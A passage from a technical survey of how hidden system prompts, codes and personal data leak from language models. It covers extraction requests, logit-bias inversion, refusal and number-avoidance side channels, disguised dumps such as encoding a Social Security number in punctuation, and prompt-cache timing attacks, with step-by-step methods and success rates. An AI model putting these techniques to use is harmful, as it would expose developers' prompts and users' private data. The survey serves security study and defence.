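When the standard deviation is 100 milliseconds, an attacker needs 6 queries to detect a difference of 200 milliseconds, since 4 · 5.41 · (100/200)² is about 5.4, and about 8,700 queries to detect a difference of 5 milliseconds. These figures are invented, but some of the delays that researchers have measured on real services are also easy to detect and others hard, as a later section discusses.

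These calculations assume that each reply is an independent sample. If the service stores its answers, repeating a question gives the attacker no new information, so the attacker has to vary the wording, and each wording may have its own refusal rate. The attacker also needs to know the two rates, which usually means testing a copy of the application with a known secret. If the provider updates the model or the network becomes busier during the attack, the averages shift for reasons unrelated to the secret, and more queries don't correct the error.

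In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) tests the repetition law on actual text. He gave a small chatbot, Olmo 3, a hidden prompt saying that it loved either owls or trains, and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. The numbers contained no visible trace of the prompt. He then used the version of Olmo from before its chatbot training to calculate how probable each sequence was after a description of an owl-loving assistant and after one of a train-loving assistant. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is the evidence from one reply, and he added these up over several replies.

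With one reply, the evidence ranked an owl sequence above a train sequence 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 30 replies on each side, it did so 96% of the time. If the evidence from each reply is independent and normally distributed, the formula for delays predicts 95%, well within the experiment's margin of error. By the same arithmetic, deciding between the two prompts with a 1% error rate would take about 116 replies.

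Repetition didn't always help. Amram tried to distinguish a prompt about secretly wanting to harm the user from one about secretly wanting to befriend them. With 30 number sequences, accuracy was 52%, no better than chance, while ordinary written answers gave 88%. He designed the method to audit models for hidden intentions, and it needs a description of each candidate prompt. An attacker would have to come up with those descriptions first, which is much of the work of finding the secret.

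### What Kaneko and Baldwin counted

In *Bits Leaked per Query* (October 2025), Kaneko and Baldwin tested whether the number of queries an attack needs falls in proportion to the information leaked per query. They attacked seven models: gpt-4o-mini (which they label GPT-4), DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. The attacks aimed to extract a system prompt, obtain a harmful reply, or recover an article that the researchers had trained the model to forget.

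For system prompts, the attacks started from 20 handwritten requests. Two methods revised the request in response to the model's behaviour, one by changing tokens in an added suffix and the other by having a second model rewrite a refused request. A third method paraphrased the original request without using the feedback. Each attack ended when it succeeded or reached 2,000 queries. An attack succeeded if the extracted prompt scored at least 0.80 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of two texts matches in the same order.

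Across the three aims, the attacks took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the answer, about a hundred with token probabilities, and a few dozen with the model's visible reasoning. Kaneko and Baldwin also trained a small model to estimate the mutual information between what the attacker saw and whether the attack succeeded. For the two methods that used feedback, the number of queries fell in almost exact inverse proportion to this estimate, with slopes between −1.03 and −0.97 on logarithmic axes. For plain paraphrasing, which didn't use feedback, the slopes were between −0.32 and 0.26, so leaking more information didn't consistently reduce the number of queries.

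The paper explains these results with a bound that does not hold in general, which is that an attacker needs at least log₂(1/ε) / I queries to achieve an error of ε. If a secret is equally likely to be yes or no and the assistant always answers the question correctly, one query reveals it with certainty, but the formula gives a minimum of 6.6 at I = 1 and ε = 1%. The bound also fails when the answers are noisy. If the assistant refuses 50% of the time for one value of the secret and 55% for the other, the formula gives a minimum of about 3,700 queries, but counting refusals achieves the same error with 2,150.

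The mistake is in the step from Fano's inequality to the bound. Fano's inequality gives the amount of the secret's entropy that the replies must remove. That amount never exceeds H, however small the allowed error, whereas log₂(1/ε) grows without limit as ε shrinks, so the formula can give too many queries. For long secrets it gives too few. With perfect yes/no answers, it gives 7 queries for finding a 95-bit code, which actually takes 96. Kaneko and Baldwin derive the correct floor, ((1 − ε)H − 1) / I, for secrets with many possible values, but then replace it with the simpler expression, which no longer depends on the secret's length.

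The formula has the right form for one task, repeating a noisy query. The chance of error in that task falls exponentially with the number of observations, as *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* also shows, so the number needed to reach an error probability of ε grows with log(1/ε). The measured inverse proportion may also be real, even though the bound meant to explain it fails.

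In the experiments, "a thousand queries" refers to the attempts made before a direct dump of the system prompt succeeded. Every attack on a system prompt ended with a single reply that contained most of the text, so the figure doesn't measure how long it takes to piece a prompt together from small clues. The mutual information in the experiments is about whether an attack succeeded, which is at most 1 bit, and a prompt of several hundred words contains far more than that.

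An attacker may need queries for two purposes. The first is to find a request that works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the attacker needs 1/p attempts on average and about 4.6/p for a 99% chance of success. These numbers don't depend on the length of the secret, provided it fits in a reply. The second purpose is to collect the secret's bits through a side channel, and the number of queries this takes grows with every bit.

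An attacker may also need to search for a working request only once. The French translation request in the audit of 363 models got the code from 116 of them, and a request that works on one application may work on the next. Hui and colleagues ran most of the search on the attacker's own machine, without querying the victim. Reading a secret over many queries, however, has to be repeated for each new secret. If a company changes the code in its prompt every night, an attacker halfway through reading it has to start again, but one who knows a working request needs only one query to get the new code.

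The number of queries needed also depends heavily on where the search starts. The 20 handwritten requests in Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments mostly demand the system prompt outright, which developers train models to refuse. Zheng and colleagues reported an average of 2.8 turns for an agent that could choose among 28 approaches, although they used a looser standard for success. The figure of a thousand queries therefore comes from certain attacks on certain models, most of them small and none of them recent, and one query could be enough with a better opening request.

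In Kaneko and Baldwin's tests, attacks needed more queries when the models' replies were less random. This is consistent with an attacker searching for a reply that dumps the hidden information, because varied replies give more chances of finding one. Less randomness wouldn't necessarily hinder an attacker reading a side channel, where randomness is usually noise.

### Recovering a prompt from token probabilities

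Token probabilities sped up the search in those experiments because they showed the attacker which changes were helping. They are also a side channel, because the full list covers thousands of tokens that the model will almost certainly not use. A hidden instruction to talk like a pirate might make "ahoy" ten times as likely as usual in a reply about tax, yet still so unlikely that it never appears. An attacker could detect that increase from the probabilities but not from the text of the reply.

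Recovering a prompt from a model's output is called language model inversion. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) first checked that the model's next-token probabilities hold enough information to recover the prompt. They took 100 passages from Wikipedia, replaced one word near the beginning of each with a synonym, and compared the model's probabilities for the token that followed the passage. When the replaced word was far back, the probabilities of the most likely tokens hardly changed, but those of unlikely tokens still changed slightly.

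They then trained a second model, the inverter, on 2.33 million prompts and the probabilities that Llama 2 produced after each. Given the probabilities for a single position, it recovered 27% of unseen prompts exactly from the basic model and 23% from the chat version. Many of its errors kept the structure of the prompt but changed the names, which makes such output useless for recovering a credential or a customer's name. For example, it turned a question about Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* into one about *The Catcher in the Rye*.

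On the base model, the best handwritten request for a dump recovered 37% of prompts exactly, more than the inverter did. On the chat version, none of the 20 requests recovered any prompt exactly. Training the chat model to refuse such requests gave less protection against the inverter, because the inverter didn't ask the model to disclose anything.

Services rarely return the whole list of probabilities. Morris and colleagues showed how to rebuild it from a service that returns only the most likely token but lets the customer add a bonus to any token's score, a setting known as logit bias. For each token, the attacker searches for the smallest bonus that makes it come first, halving the range each time. That bonus equals the gap between the token's score and the top token's score. Each token takes one query per bit of precision, so Llama 2's 32,000 tokens at 16 bits each require 512,000 queries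 for one position in one reply.

Without logit bias, an attacker could still repeat a query and count how often each token comes next. But a token with a probability of one in a million appears about once in a million replies, and the inverter worked poorly until it had almost the entire list of probabilities. The short lists that some services return don't help much either. In a test on Llama 3.1 for a different purpose, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found that the 20 most likely tokens, a typical limit, included only 2–3% of the refusal-related words whose probabilities the test needed.

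Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, describe a method that needs fewer probabilities. A model's last step multiplies a list of D internal numbers by a fixed table to get a score for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary. Since D is much smaller than V, the scores can't vary freely, and D + 1 well-chosen probabilities contain all the information in the full set of V probabilities. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimate that this method needs about 4,600 probabilities, compared with 100,277 for the earlier method.

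This saving let them use many positions in the reply where Morris and colleagues had used one. Later positions help because a reply often addresses different parts of the prompt as it proceeds. With 64 positions, their inverter recovered 51% of the prompts given to Llama 2 Chat exactly, up from 23%. On a set of programming requests unlike its training data, it recovered 60%, compared with 17% for the best previous method. It recovered only 33% of prompts from the newer Llama 3 Instruct, though that test used only 32 positions.

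The inverter recovered system prompts, which an attacker would usually want, much less accurately than ordinary prompts. Token overlap with the original, scored from 0 to 100, was 89 for ordinary prompts but 38 and 34 for two collections of system prompts. Further training on 50 examples from each collection raised these scores to 51 and 44. A prompt recovered with a score of 50 may reveal what an application is for, but it is far from a usable copy.

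The researchers ran the models themselves, so they could read the probabilities directly. Through a service that offers only logit bias, reading 4,600 probabilities at 16 bits each would take about 74,000 queries for one position and 4.7 million for 64 positions. A provider can prevent this version of the attack by withdrawing logit bias. Nazir and colleagues noted that some providers had done so by 2025 but others still offered it.

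### Inverting the reply itself

Other researchers have tried to work from the text alone, without probabilities. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) distinguishes between recovering another user's message, where someone may see only one reply to it, and recovering a system prompt, where they can keep asking questions and collect as many replies as they like.

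In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) tried to recover a prompt from a single reply, which is harder than using many. An earlier text-only method used about 64 replies for each prompt. They trained a model from scratch to write backwards, predicting each token from the ones that follow it. To make the training data, they had the target model generate a passage starting from every token in its vocabulary, then reversed the passages. After further training on 400 real prompts, the backwards model reads a reply from the end and continues past its beginning to predict the prompt.

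Training takes many queries, at least one for every token in the vocabulary on each pass through the data, but the attacker can then use the same backwards model on any number of replies. In that respect, the training queries are like those used to search for an attack, and they don't have to go to the victim's application.

The recovered prompts scored 64 out of 100 for token overlap in a test on 100 prompts of about 25 to 30 tokens, with a very small version of Qwen3 as the target. The paper also reports a score of 65 for exact matches. This can't be the percentage of prompts recovered in full, because each perfect copy would score 100 for overlap and the average would be at least 65. When the same backwards model was given replies from Llama 2, the overlap fell to 12, although the score for similarity in meaning stayed at 84. The model had learned Qwen's wording, so from another model's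 replies it could recover the subject of the prompt but little of its text.

These were users' questions, and a reply to a short question usually repeats much of it. A system prompt, by contrast, covers many situations, most of them unrelated to any one question. If a refund limit has no effect on replies about opening hours, the mutual information between the limit and those replies is zero, and even a thousand of them reveal nothing about it. The attacker has to ask something whose answer depends on the limit.

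## Inferring a secret from refusals and word choice

An assistant can reveal a secret without ever stating it if the secret changes how it behaves. Suppose a developer tells an assistant to keep the code 47 private, and a user repeatedly asks for lists of random two-digit numbers. If the assistant leaves out 47 because it is secret, a single list won't reveal the omission, because a short list leaves out most numbers anyway. After enough lists, 47 may be the only number that has never appeared. The assistant has followed its instructions every time, and a filter that searches its replies for the code would find nothing.

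### Refusing to repeat part of a code

A refusal is easier to notice than a missing number. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues looked for refusals late in their audit, after Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.6-Pro had resisted their direct requests for the code. They asked it to repeat lists of random three-character strings. Some lists also included "Hpw", the first three characters of the code, some included "hpw", which has the wrong capitalisation, and others contained no part of the code. They sent each kind of list 20 times to MiMo and two other models.

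| Model | Refusals with no fragment | With "Hpw" | With "hpw" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 0 of 20 | 8 (40%) | 3 (15%) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 of 20 | 10 (50%) | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 20 | 0 | 0 |

MiMo's replies sometimes included a reason for omitting a string. One reply repeated the other 25 strings and included the explanation that the last was left off because it overlapped with information MiMo had to protect. An attacker can learn from this which guess was right. Gemini repeated every string, including the real fragment. This was safer because users learn nothing new from a model that repeats any string on request.

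If a model never refuses a wrong guess, a single refusal proves a guess right. The attacker needs to repeat a query only to rule a guess out, because the model sometimes accepts correct guesses too. MiMo would accept a correct fragment ten times in a row with probability 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, and DeepSeek would accept one seven times in a row with probability 0.5⁷, or 0.8%. Testing one guess therefore takes up to about 10 queries on MiMo and 7 on DeepSeek. When a guess is as likely to be right as wrong, each reply provides 0.24 bits on MiMo and 0.31 on DeepSeek.

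Nobody has extracted the whole code this way, but the number of queries needed can be estimated. There are 62³ = 238,328 possible three-character strings, and a 16-character code contains 14 of them. The other strings in each list were random, so an attacker could replace them with guesses and test 26 at a time. At MiMo's refusal rate, the first refusal would come after about 1,500 queries on average. The attacker could then split the refused list to find the fragment. Once two neighbouring characters are known, there are only 62 possible strings for the next one. Halving that list six times, with up to ten repeats each time, would take at most 60 queries, so the remaining 13 characters would take up to about 800. The total would be a few thousand queries, or tens of thousands if each list tests only one guess.

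That estimate is uncertain because the study tested only one fragment, the opening of the code, and a model may be less likely to recognise a piece from the middle. With 20 trials, MiMo's true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. Even with no refusals in 20 harmless controls, the false-refusal rate could be as high as about 14%, because a model that refused one harmless list in seven would still accept 20 in a row about 5% of the time. With a 14% false-refusal rate, settling one guess would take about 56 repeats on MiMo and 30 on DeepSeek, and false refusals would outnumber true ones by more than 200 to one in the search for the first fragment.

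Zoppi Serpa and colleagues tested echoes and other side channels in 342 conversations with 12 models and never recovered the code. An attacker wouldn't need side channels against DeepSeek, because it had already printed the code when asked for a paraphrase in another language.

### Numbers a model avoids

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary replies reveal a secret number in eight commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The system prompt contained a random code of one, two, four or eight digits and told the model never to reveal it, hint at it or encode it. As a check, the researchers sent each model five direct requests for each of four codes, and the models refused all 160. This is weak evidence that the models resist a direct dump, because five of the eight printed their code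 in the audit of 363 models, though a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro did not.

Requests for things like a list or grid of random numbers leaked the most. In an idealised case, a model is equally likely to choose any of 100 two-digit numbers except the secret. A list of 25 numbers then rules out about 22 candidates, which gives 0.36 bits of information. Ten lists leave about nine candidates, and twenty usually leave one or two.

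Real models don't choose evenly. If a model's favourite number is missing, that is strong evidence, while the absence of a number it rarely picks means little. The researchers therefore trained a decoder, a small language model that reads a reply and estimates the probability of each value for each digit of the secret. An attacker can make the training data without touching the victim's application, by writing a similar system prompt, inserting known codes and querying the public model. To combine several replies r₁ … rₖ, the attacker computes

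score(d) = Σ log P(d | rᵢ)

for each possible digit d and picks the highest. With all digits equally likely beforehand, this is the same method of adding up evidence that Amram used to tell owl prompts from train prompts.

For each model and code length, Fairoze and colleagues drew 1,000 random codes, collected ten replies per code from each of 18 request templates, and tested the decoders on a tenth of the codes. The decoders recovered every one-digit code on six of the eight models, and every two-digit code on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, the best decoders recovered 82% of codes on Opus and 44% on Gemini, compared with 0.01% for guessing. With eight digits, the best decoder got 41% of Gemini's individual digits right, compared with 10% by chance. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked nothing measurable at four digits or more.

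These results are best cases, because the researchers report the template, decoder and number of queries that worked best for each model and length. A different decoder trained on shuffled labels did barely better than chance, so the leak is not an artefact of training. But the two-digit results come from codes that the decoder had also seen in training. This is a realistic test, since an attacker can easily train on all 100 codes, but it is less informative about longer secrets.

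The 82% recovery rate came from adapting each request to the digits already found. The attacker asks for 100 random four-digit numbers and infers the first digit of the code, then asks for numbers that start with that digit to infer the second, and continues with one query per digit. With 13.3 bits of entropy and an 18% error rate, Fano's inequality, used in the previous section, implies that the four replies carried an average of at least (0.82 · 13.3 − 1) / 4, or about 2.5 bits per query. Each reply can carry more information than a yes/no answer because it contains 100 numbers. On Gemini, the same method recovered 23% of codes, while fixed requests recovered 44%.

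For two-digit codes, the paper reports that the decoder's remaining uncertainty, out of 6.64 bits, was as low as 0.54 bits for Gemini and 2.06 for Opus. It doesn't give the number of queries behind each figure. If each result used all ten replies from a single template, Gemini leaked about 0.6 bits per query and Opus about 0.46.

### Why a stricter instruction can leak more

Fairoze and colleagues attribute the leak to suppression, which they measure as

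1 − P(secret) / P(uniform),

where P(secret) is how often the protected number appears among the model's numbers of that length and P(uniform) is how often an evenly random choice would produce it. A value of 1 means that the model never writes the secret. Across the eight models, those that suppressed more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Most of that reflects the gap between the leaky models and the resistant ones. Opus suppressed its secret slightly less than GPT-5.4 did, yet leaked more.

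The secret must also affect how often the model writes other numbers that begin like it, because avoiding the exact secret can't fully explain the decoder's success. A list of 100 random four-digit numbers omits any given number, secret or not, about 99% of the time. With eight digits, the exact number would almost never appear by chance, but the decoder identified the first digit of Gemini's code every time.

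The wording of the instruction made a large difference on Opus and GPT-5.4. The researchers trained a decoder on replies under one instruction, then tested it under four others without retraining. On Opus, it identified 64% of digits when a long formal policy protected a two-digit code, but only 5%, which is below chance, when the prompt simply said to keep the secret private. On GPT-5.4, the same change of wording cut accuracy from 62% to 17%. On Gemini, accuracy stayed between 66% and 71% under every instruction. The lower accuracy on Opus is probably not just the decoder's failure to adapt, because Opus also suppressed the code much less under the casual wording. An attacker who retrained the decoder might still do better.

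Realistic prompts also contain other numbers. When Fairoze and colleagues added some, the decoder could recover the protected number but not the others, which supports the idea that protection causes the leak. On Opus, it recovered 38% of two-digit codes when the prompt named the code explicitly among a few other numbers, but 3% when the code was one line in a cluttered memory file. On GPT-5.4, recovery fell from 49% to 1%. On Gemini, it was 54% with the first prompt and 60% with the second. In a similar test with four-digit codes, recovery was between 0.3% and 2.3% on Opus and Gemini. This is at least 30 times chance but far below 82%, although the decoding method may account for part of the difference.

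For the attack to work, the attacker must also know the secret's length, because the decoder outputs a fixed number of digits. The prompt must also single out the value to protect, because a general instruction to be discreet gives the model no particular number to avoid.

Most of the queries go into training the decoder. About 4,000 were enough for two-digit codes, which cost $3 on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, $54 on Opus and $209 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The adaptive attack on four-digit codes took 200,000 queries, which cost about $5,000 on Opus. The attacker sends these queries to the public model, so the victim doesn't see them. The attacker can also use the decoder against other applications built on that model.

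A secret can also leave traces in text without digits. The researchers took 178 requests that real users had sent to chatbots, gave the models a one-digit secret, and removed every digit from the replies. A decoder that used only the general meaning of the text identified Opus's secret 61% of the time. One that used features of the reply's length identified GPT-5.4's secret 41% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Suppression doesn't obviously explain these results, because removing every digit also hides which one the model avoided. The test had only 80 cases, and choosing among ten values is much easier than recovering a long code.

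### Stories that hint at a word

A secret word or idea can influence what a model writes about. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven models a secret word, such as "violin", "patience" or "invoice", told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. None of the stories contained the word, but one model with the secret "violin" described a slender stringed instrument and its bow, and another with "lighthouse" wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

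The researchers measured the leak in two ways. In the first, a model read two stories with different secrets and had to say which one went with a given word, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the second, the model read one story and had up to 20 guesses at the word. The same model wrote and read the stories, except in tests of transfer between models.

A comparison with accuracy a provides 1 − h(a) bits, where h(a) is again the entropy of a yes/no event with probability a. An accuracy well below 50% is as useful as one well above it, because an attacker who knows the reader tends to be wrong can reverse its answers. The bits in this table are calculated from the published accuracies.

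| Writer | Accuracy when told not to reveal | Bits per comparison | Accuracy when told to avoid all associations | Bits per comparison | Word named within 20 guesses (not told to avoid associations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 0.26 | 26.7% | 0.16 | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 0.24 | 25.0% | 0.19 | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 0.23 | 47.5% | 0.002 | 13 of 30 |
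| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 0.12 | 26.0% | 0.17 | 8 of 30 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 0.06 | 30.3% | 0.12 | 1 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 0.01 | 21.0% | 0.26 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 0.02 | 8.8% | 0.57 | 1 of 30 |

Each comparison uses two stories, so the figures per query are lower if the victim model generates both. An attacker can save queries by generating one story on a copy of the model.

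If each comparison were independent, about 10 on Llama 4 or about 65 on Grok 4 would be enough to decide between two words with a 1% error rate. But some words are consistently harder than others. With GPT-5.4, the reader was right every time for "entropy" and wrong every time for "bracket". Collecting more stories about a word doesn't help if the reader misreads them all the same way, unless the attacker has tested that word beforehand and knows to reverse the answer.

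When told to avoid all associations with the secret word, most models wrote about things conspicuously far from it. When the word was "patience", Opus wrote about a man smashing a plate and driving at over 90 miles an hour. This protects against an attacker who has no idea what the secret is, as the number of words named within 20 guesses fell from 45 to 2 out of 210. But GPT-5.4's stories became far more useful to an attacker deciding between two candidates, with the information per comparison rising from 0.02 to 0.57 bits.

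A comparison between two words yields at most 1 bit, however revealing the story is. Naming the word can yield more. If a secret were one of 4,000 equally likely nouns and a shortlist of 20 contained it 47% of the time, as it did for Opus, one story would yield at least 2.6 bits. The attacker would still have to find out which of the 20 was right. The experiment did this by stopping when the reader named the word.

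The 420 comparisons per model are weaker evidence than they appear, because they come from every pairing of just 15 stories, in both orders and with each word as the target. A few unusually revealing stories can therefore affect many results, but the significance tests treat the comparisons as independent. It is more reassuring that Holtzman and West repeated the experiment with 15 randomly chosen nouns, such as "panel" and "banker". Accuracy was between 60% and 70% for the four models that had scored highest. Other models could also detect the leak, and Opus matched words to DeepSeek's stories with 87% accuracy, better than DeepSeek did.

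Short replies leaked much less. When asked for a joke, Opus told the same one about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets, and even a capable reader can't tell secrets apart from identical replies. Most five-paragraph essays didn't leak either, even though they were nearly as long as the stories, perhaps because their fixed structure left fewer choices. Small models leaked little or nothing, while accuracy reached 83–84% for larger models in two families. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models keep track of the prompt better and have more varied things to write about, so a secret can determine which of two equally good ideas they use.

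The models were also told to focus on a decoy word. With Llama 4, the reader could no longer identify the real secret better than chance but identified the decoy 71% of the time. The instruction helped other models less and didn't help Sonnet at all.

### Detecting a memory that an email doesn't mention

Real secrets are rarely single words. Fairoze and colleagues also tested 15 facts that an assistant might remember from one user's profile, such as a health condition or a financial event. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 random selections of these facts, had it perform ordinary writing tasks, and trained a decoder to identify which facts had been in the prompt. The decoder detected a fact 64% of the time when it was present and 32% of the time when it was absent. A model that looked only for facts stated in the text had rates of 8% and 2%.

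In one example, Opus wrote an email to a performance review committee about changes in an employee's productivity. The email mentioned four days of leave for court appearances, which both methods detected. It didn't mention that the employee had read two books about adoption, but the decoder correctly inferred that this fact was in the prompt.

If a fact is present half the time, rates of 64% and 32% provide about 0.07 bits per reply. By the formula for repeated queries, an attacker would need about 48 independent replies to be 99% sure of one fact. The attacker could simply receive that many emails written with the assistant's help, without questioning it about the fact. But replies based on the same profile may share quirks that more emails don't average out. The experiment also covered only one profile and one model. It tested whether a given fact was present, and such a test doesn't reveal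 facts that the attacker hasn't thought of.

### Testing whether a known prompt is in use

Someone who has a copy of a system prompt may want to know whether an application uses it. An attacker may need to check an extracted prompt, or a developer may suspect a competitor of stealing theirs. Levin, Cherepanova and colleagues (2025) addressed this question in *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* with a method called Prompt Detective. Holtzman and West cite it among the work showing that outputs can be used to reconstruct or fingerprint hidden prompts. Deciding whether a text is in a hidden prompt is a form of membership inference, which attackers can also use on document stores.

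A tester can check a suspected prompt by comparing replies from the application with replies from the same underlying model running that prompt. A standard way to compare the two groups is a permutation test. The tester converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists in each group, and measures the distance D between the two averages. They then shuffle the replies into new groups of the same sizes many times, measuring the distance each time. If the prompts are the same, the original grouping is equivalent to a random split, so D should be typical of the shuffled distances. If only 1% of shuffles give a distance of D or more, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

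Ten replies can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so the smallest possible risk of wrongly declaring two identical prompts different is 1 in 126, or 0.8%. The number of replies needed to notice a real difference depends instead on how much the prompts change the replies. A pirate persona may show up after a few replies, while a changed refund limit shows up only in replies about refunds.

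For the same reason, failing to find a difference doesn't prove that the prompts match. The tester also has to use the same model, settings and tools, or the replies may differ even if the prompts are identical. The test is best at ruling out a candidate prompt, and an attacker needs a candidate to use it.

### Copying what a prompt does

A competitor may not need an application's exact prompt, since a different prompt that produces similar results is often enough. *PRSA* (2025), an attack described by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, targeted PromptBase, an online shop that sells prompts for everyday tasks. Each listing shows a free example of the prompt's output. From that one example, the attack produced working copies of 46% of the sampled prompts, at 1–12% of their sale price. The attacker doesn't have to query the seller's prompt, because the example is public.

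Such a copy can succeed while missing much of the original text. Many prompts lead to similar product descriptions, and one description isn't enough to identify which prompt produced it. The differences don't matter if the purpose is to reproduce the style, but they do if the original contains a private rule that the example never triggered.

PRSA's second target was a set of 100 popular applications in OpenAI's GPT Store. The attack obtained copies of the system prompts of 52 of them, despite protections against leaks. One was Math, which had more than 11 million conversations. The copy of its prompt revealed a hidden feature, which the developer confirmed.

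### Disguised dumps that resemble inference

Some attacks recover a secret by getting the model to output it in code. Fairoze and colleagues describe one in which a message instructs a personal assistant to encode each digit of its user's nine-digit US Social Security number as a count of punctuation marks. A smaller model found effective wording by trial and error. One query obtained the first digit and a second obtained the other eight. Both steps worked in 52 of 70 trials on Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Unlike the leaks from ordinary requests, this is a direct dump, because the model follows an instruction to write the number in a form the attacker can read. In 69 of the 70 trials on Opus, the model also wrote the number openly while working out the encoding.

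*SPORE* (Cui, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes another disguised dump, which targets personal data in an assistant's memory, such as bank account numbers, addresses and passwords. The attacker makes the data look harmless and asks for a copy with a small random change, then works through the few possible originals. The model may be less inclined to refuse because the altered copy is not the real data.

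This takes one query if it works. A single attempt succeeded 70% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6, 69% on GPT-5.4 and 35% on Qwen3.6-Plus. With five attempts, the rates rose to 80%, 94% and 63%. Cui and colleagues limited the attacker to 20 candidates and report that finding the right one took 5.45 "queries" on average. These are mostly attempts to use the recovered data, such as entering a password, and they don't have to go to the assistant. A version that also reads the most likely alternatives to each token requires no guessing, and it succeeded on 73% of first attempts with GPT-5.4.

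Cui and colleagues estimate that their attack leaks more than 1 bit per query on GPT-5.4, approaching 1.5. They use Kaneko and Baldwin's formula that ignores the secret's length, so the estimate measures how quickly repeated attempts reduce the chance of failure. A random nine-digit number has 29.9 bits of entropy, and narrowing it to a shortlist of 20 leaves 4.3. A single query with a 70% success rate would therefore provide at least 17 bits about such a number, even allowing for failed attempts.

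## Response times, shared caches and encrypted traffic

The attacks described so far reach only text in the model's own input, but response times can also reveal part of another customer's prompt. The cause is prompt caching, which saves providers and customers a lot of money. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that OpenAI gives a 90% discount on input it has already processed.

### Why a matching request starts sooner

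A model first processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of the reply, a phase called prefill. It then produces the remaining tokens one at a time. During prefill, it computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token in the prompt, and it uses them again when it processes later tokens. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts that begin with the same 1,000 tokens have identical keys and values for those tokens, whatever follows.

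A server with prompt caching keeps these numbers for a while after it finishes a request. When a new prompt arrives, the server looks for a stored prompt with the same opening and starts prefill where the two differ. A passage that appears in both prompts doesn't match if the text before it differs. Skipping the shared opening shortens the delay before the first token of the reply, which an attacker can measure by limiting replies to one token.

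*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses hardware speeds to estimate how much time caching saves. A model with 7 billion parameters performs about 14 billion calculations per token, and an Nvidia A100 chip performs at most 312 trillion per second, so processing one token takes at least 0.045 milliseconds. Loading the token's stored keys and values takes less than a hundredth of that. For a compressed model with 70 billion parameters, the paper estimates 0.45 milliseconds for processing and 0.0002 for loading.

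On the larger model, 1,000 matching tokens save nearly half a second, so one extra matching token saves less than half a millisecond. In August 2024, Song and colleagues timed live services with prompts of 200 to 2,000 tokens, and responses to cached requests typically started several hundred milliseconds sooner. An attacker can easily detect that a long document is in the cache, but it is much harder to detect that a guess is right by one more token.

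### Recovering a prompt token by token

An attacker who knows how someone's prompt begins can send that opening followed by a guess at the next token. If the guess is right, the cached match is one token longer, so the reply starts slightly sooner. The attacker then adds the token to the known opening and guesses the next one. Testing one part at a time makes the search feasible, as in blind SQL injection. Finding a twelve-word phrase drawn from a list of 2,048 words takes at most 24,576 guesses this way, compared with about 5 × 10³⁹ if each guess has to be the whole phrase.

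Song and colleagues tried this on their own server, which ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models. The victim was a chatbot with a hidden system prompt. The attacker first sent the chatbot an ordinary message, which put the system prompt into the cache, and then sent guesses directly to the server. The attack needs this direct access because a guess can match the cached prompt only if it starts at the first token, and a guess sent through the chatbot would come after the chatbot's own instructions.

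The delay also varied with activity on the chip and changes in its power supply. To compensate, the attacker compared the timing of each guess with that of a prompt that was sure to miss, made from the known opening and a rare token. A single comparison recognised 88% of correct guesses and wrongly accepted 10% of incorrect ones, which gives about half a bit of information when a guess is as likely to be right as wrong. With a majority vote over ten comparisons, the rates were 99% and 0.3%. Ten independent comparisons would have wrongly accepted only about 0.015% of incorrect guesses, so repetition removed only some of the noise.

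The server also caches the attacker's guesses, so a wrong guess would look right the second time because it would match the attacker's own earlier request. Song and colleagues cleared the cache by sending 15 unrelated requests of about 200 tokens each, which took around five seconds and worked in all 10,000 tests.

A language model trained on similar system prompts proposed the guesses. It took 5.57 guesses on average to find a token. With ten comparisons per guess and two requests per comparison, this came to 111 queries per recovered token. That average covers only tokens that were easy enough to guess, because the attack gave up on a prompt if 80 guesses failed to find the next token. The reported recovery accuracy was 89%, but that doesn't mean the attack read 89% of the system prompts. Among 200 prompts, the best 100 yielded an average of 11.6 tokens each, and the longest recovery was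 81 tokens, which took 10,260 queries.

### Using the order of replies

*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes PromptPeek, an attack that uses the order in which SGLang serves waiting requests instead of measuring milliseconds. SGLang first serves the requests with the longest cached match, to make good use of the cache.

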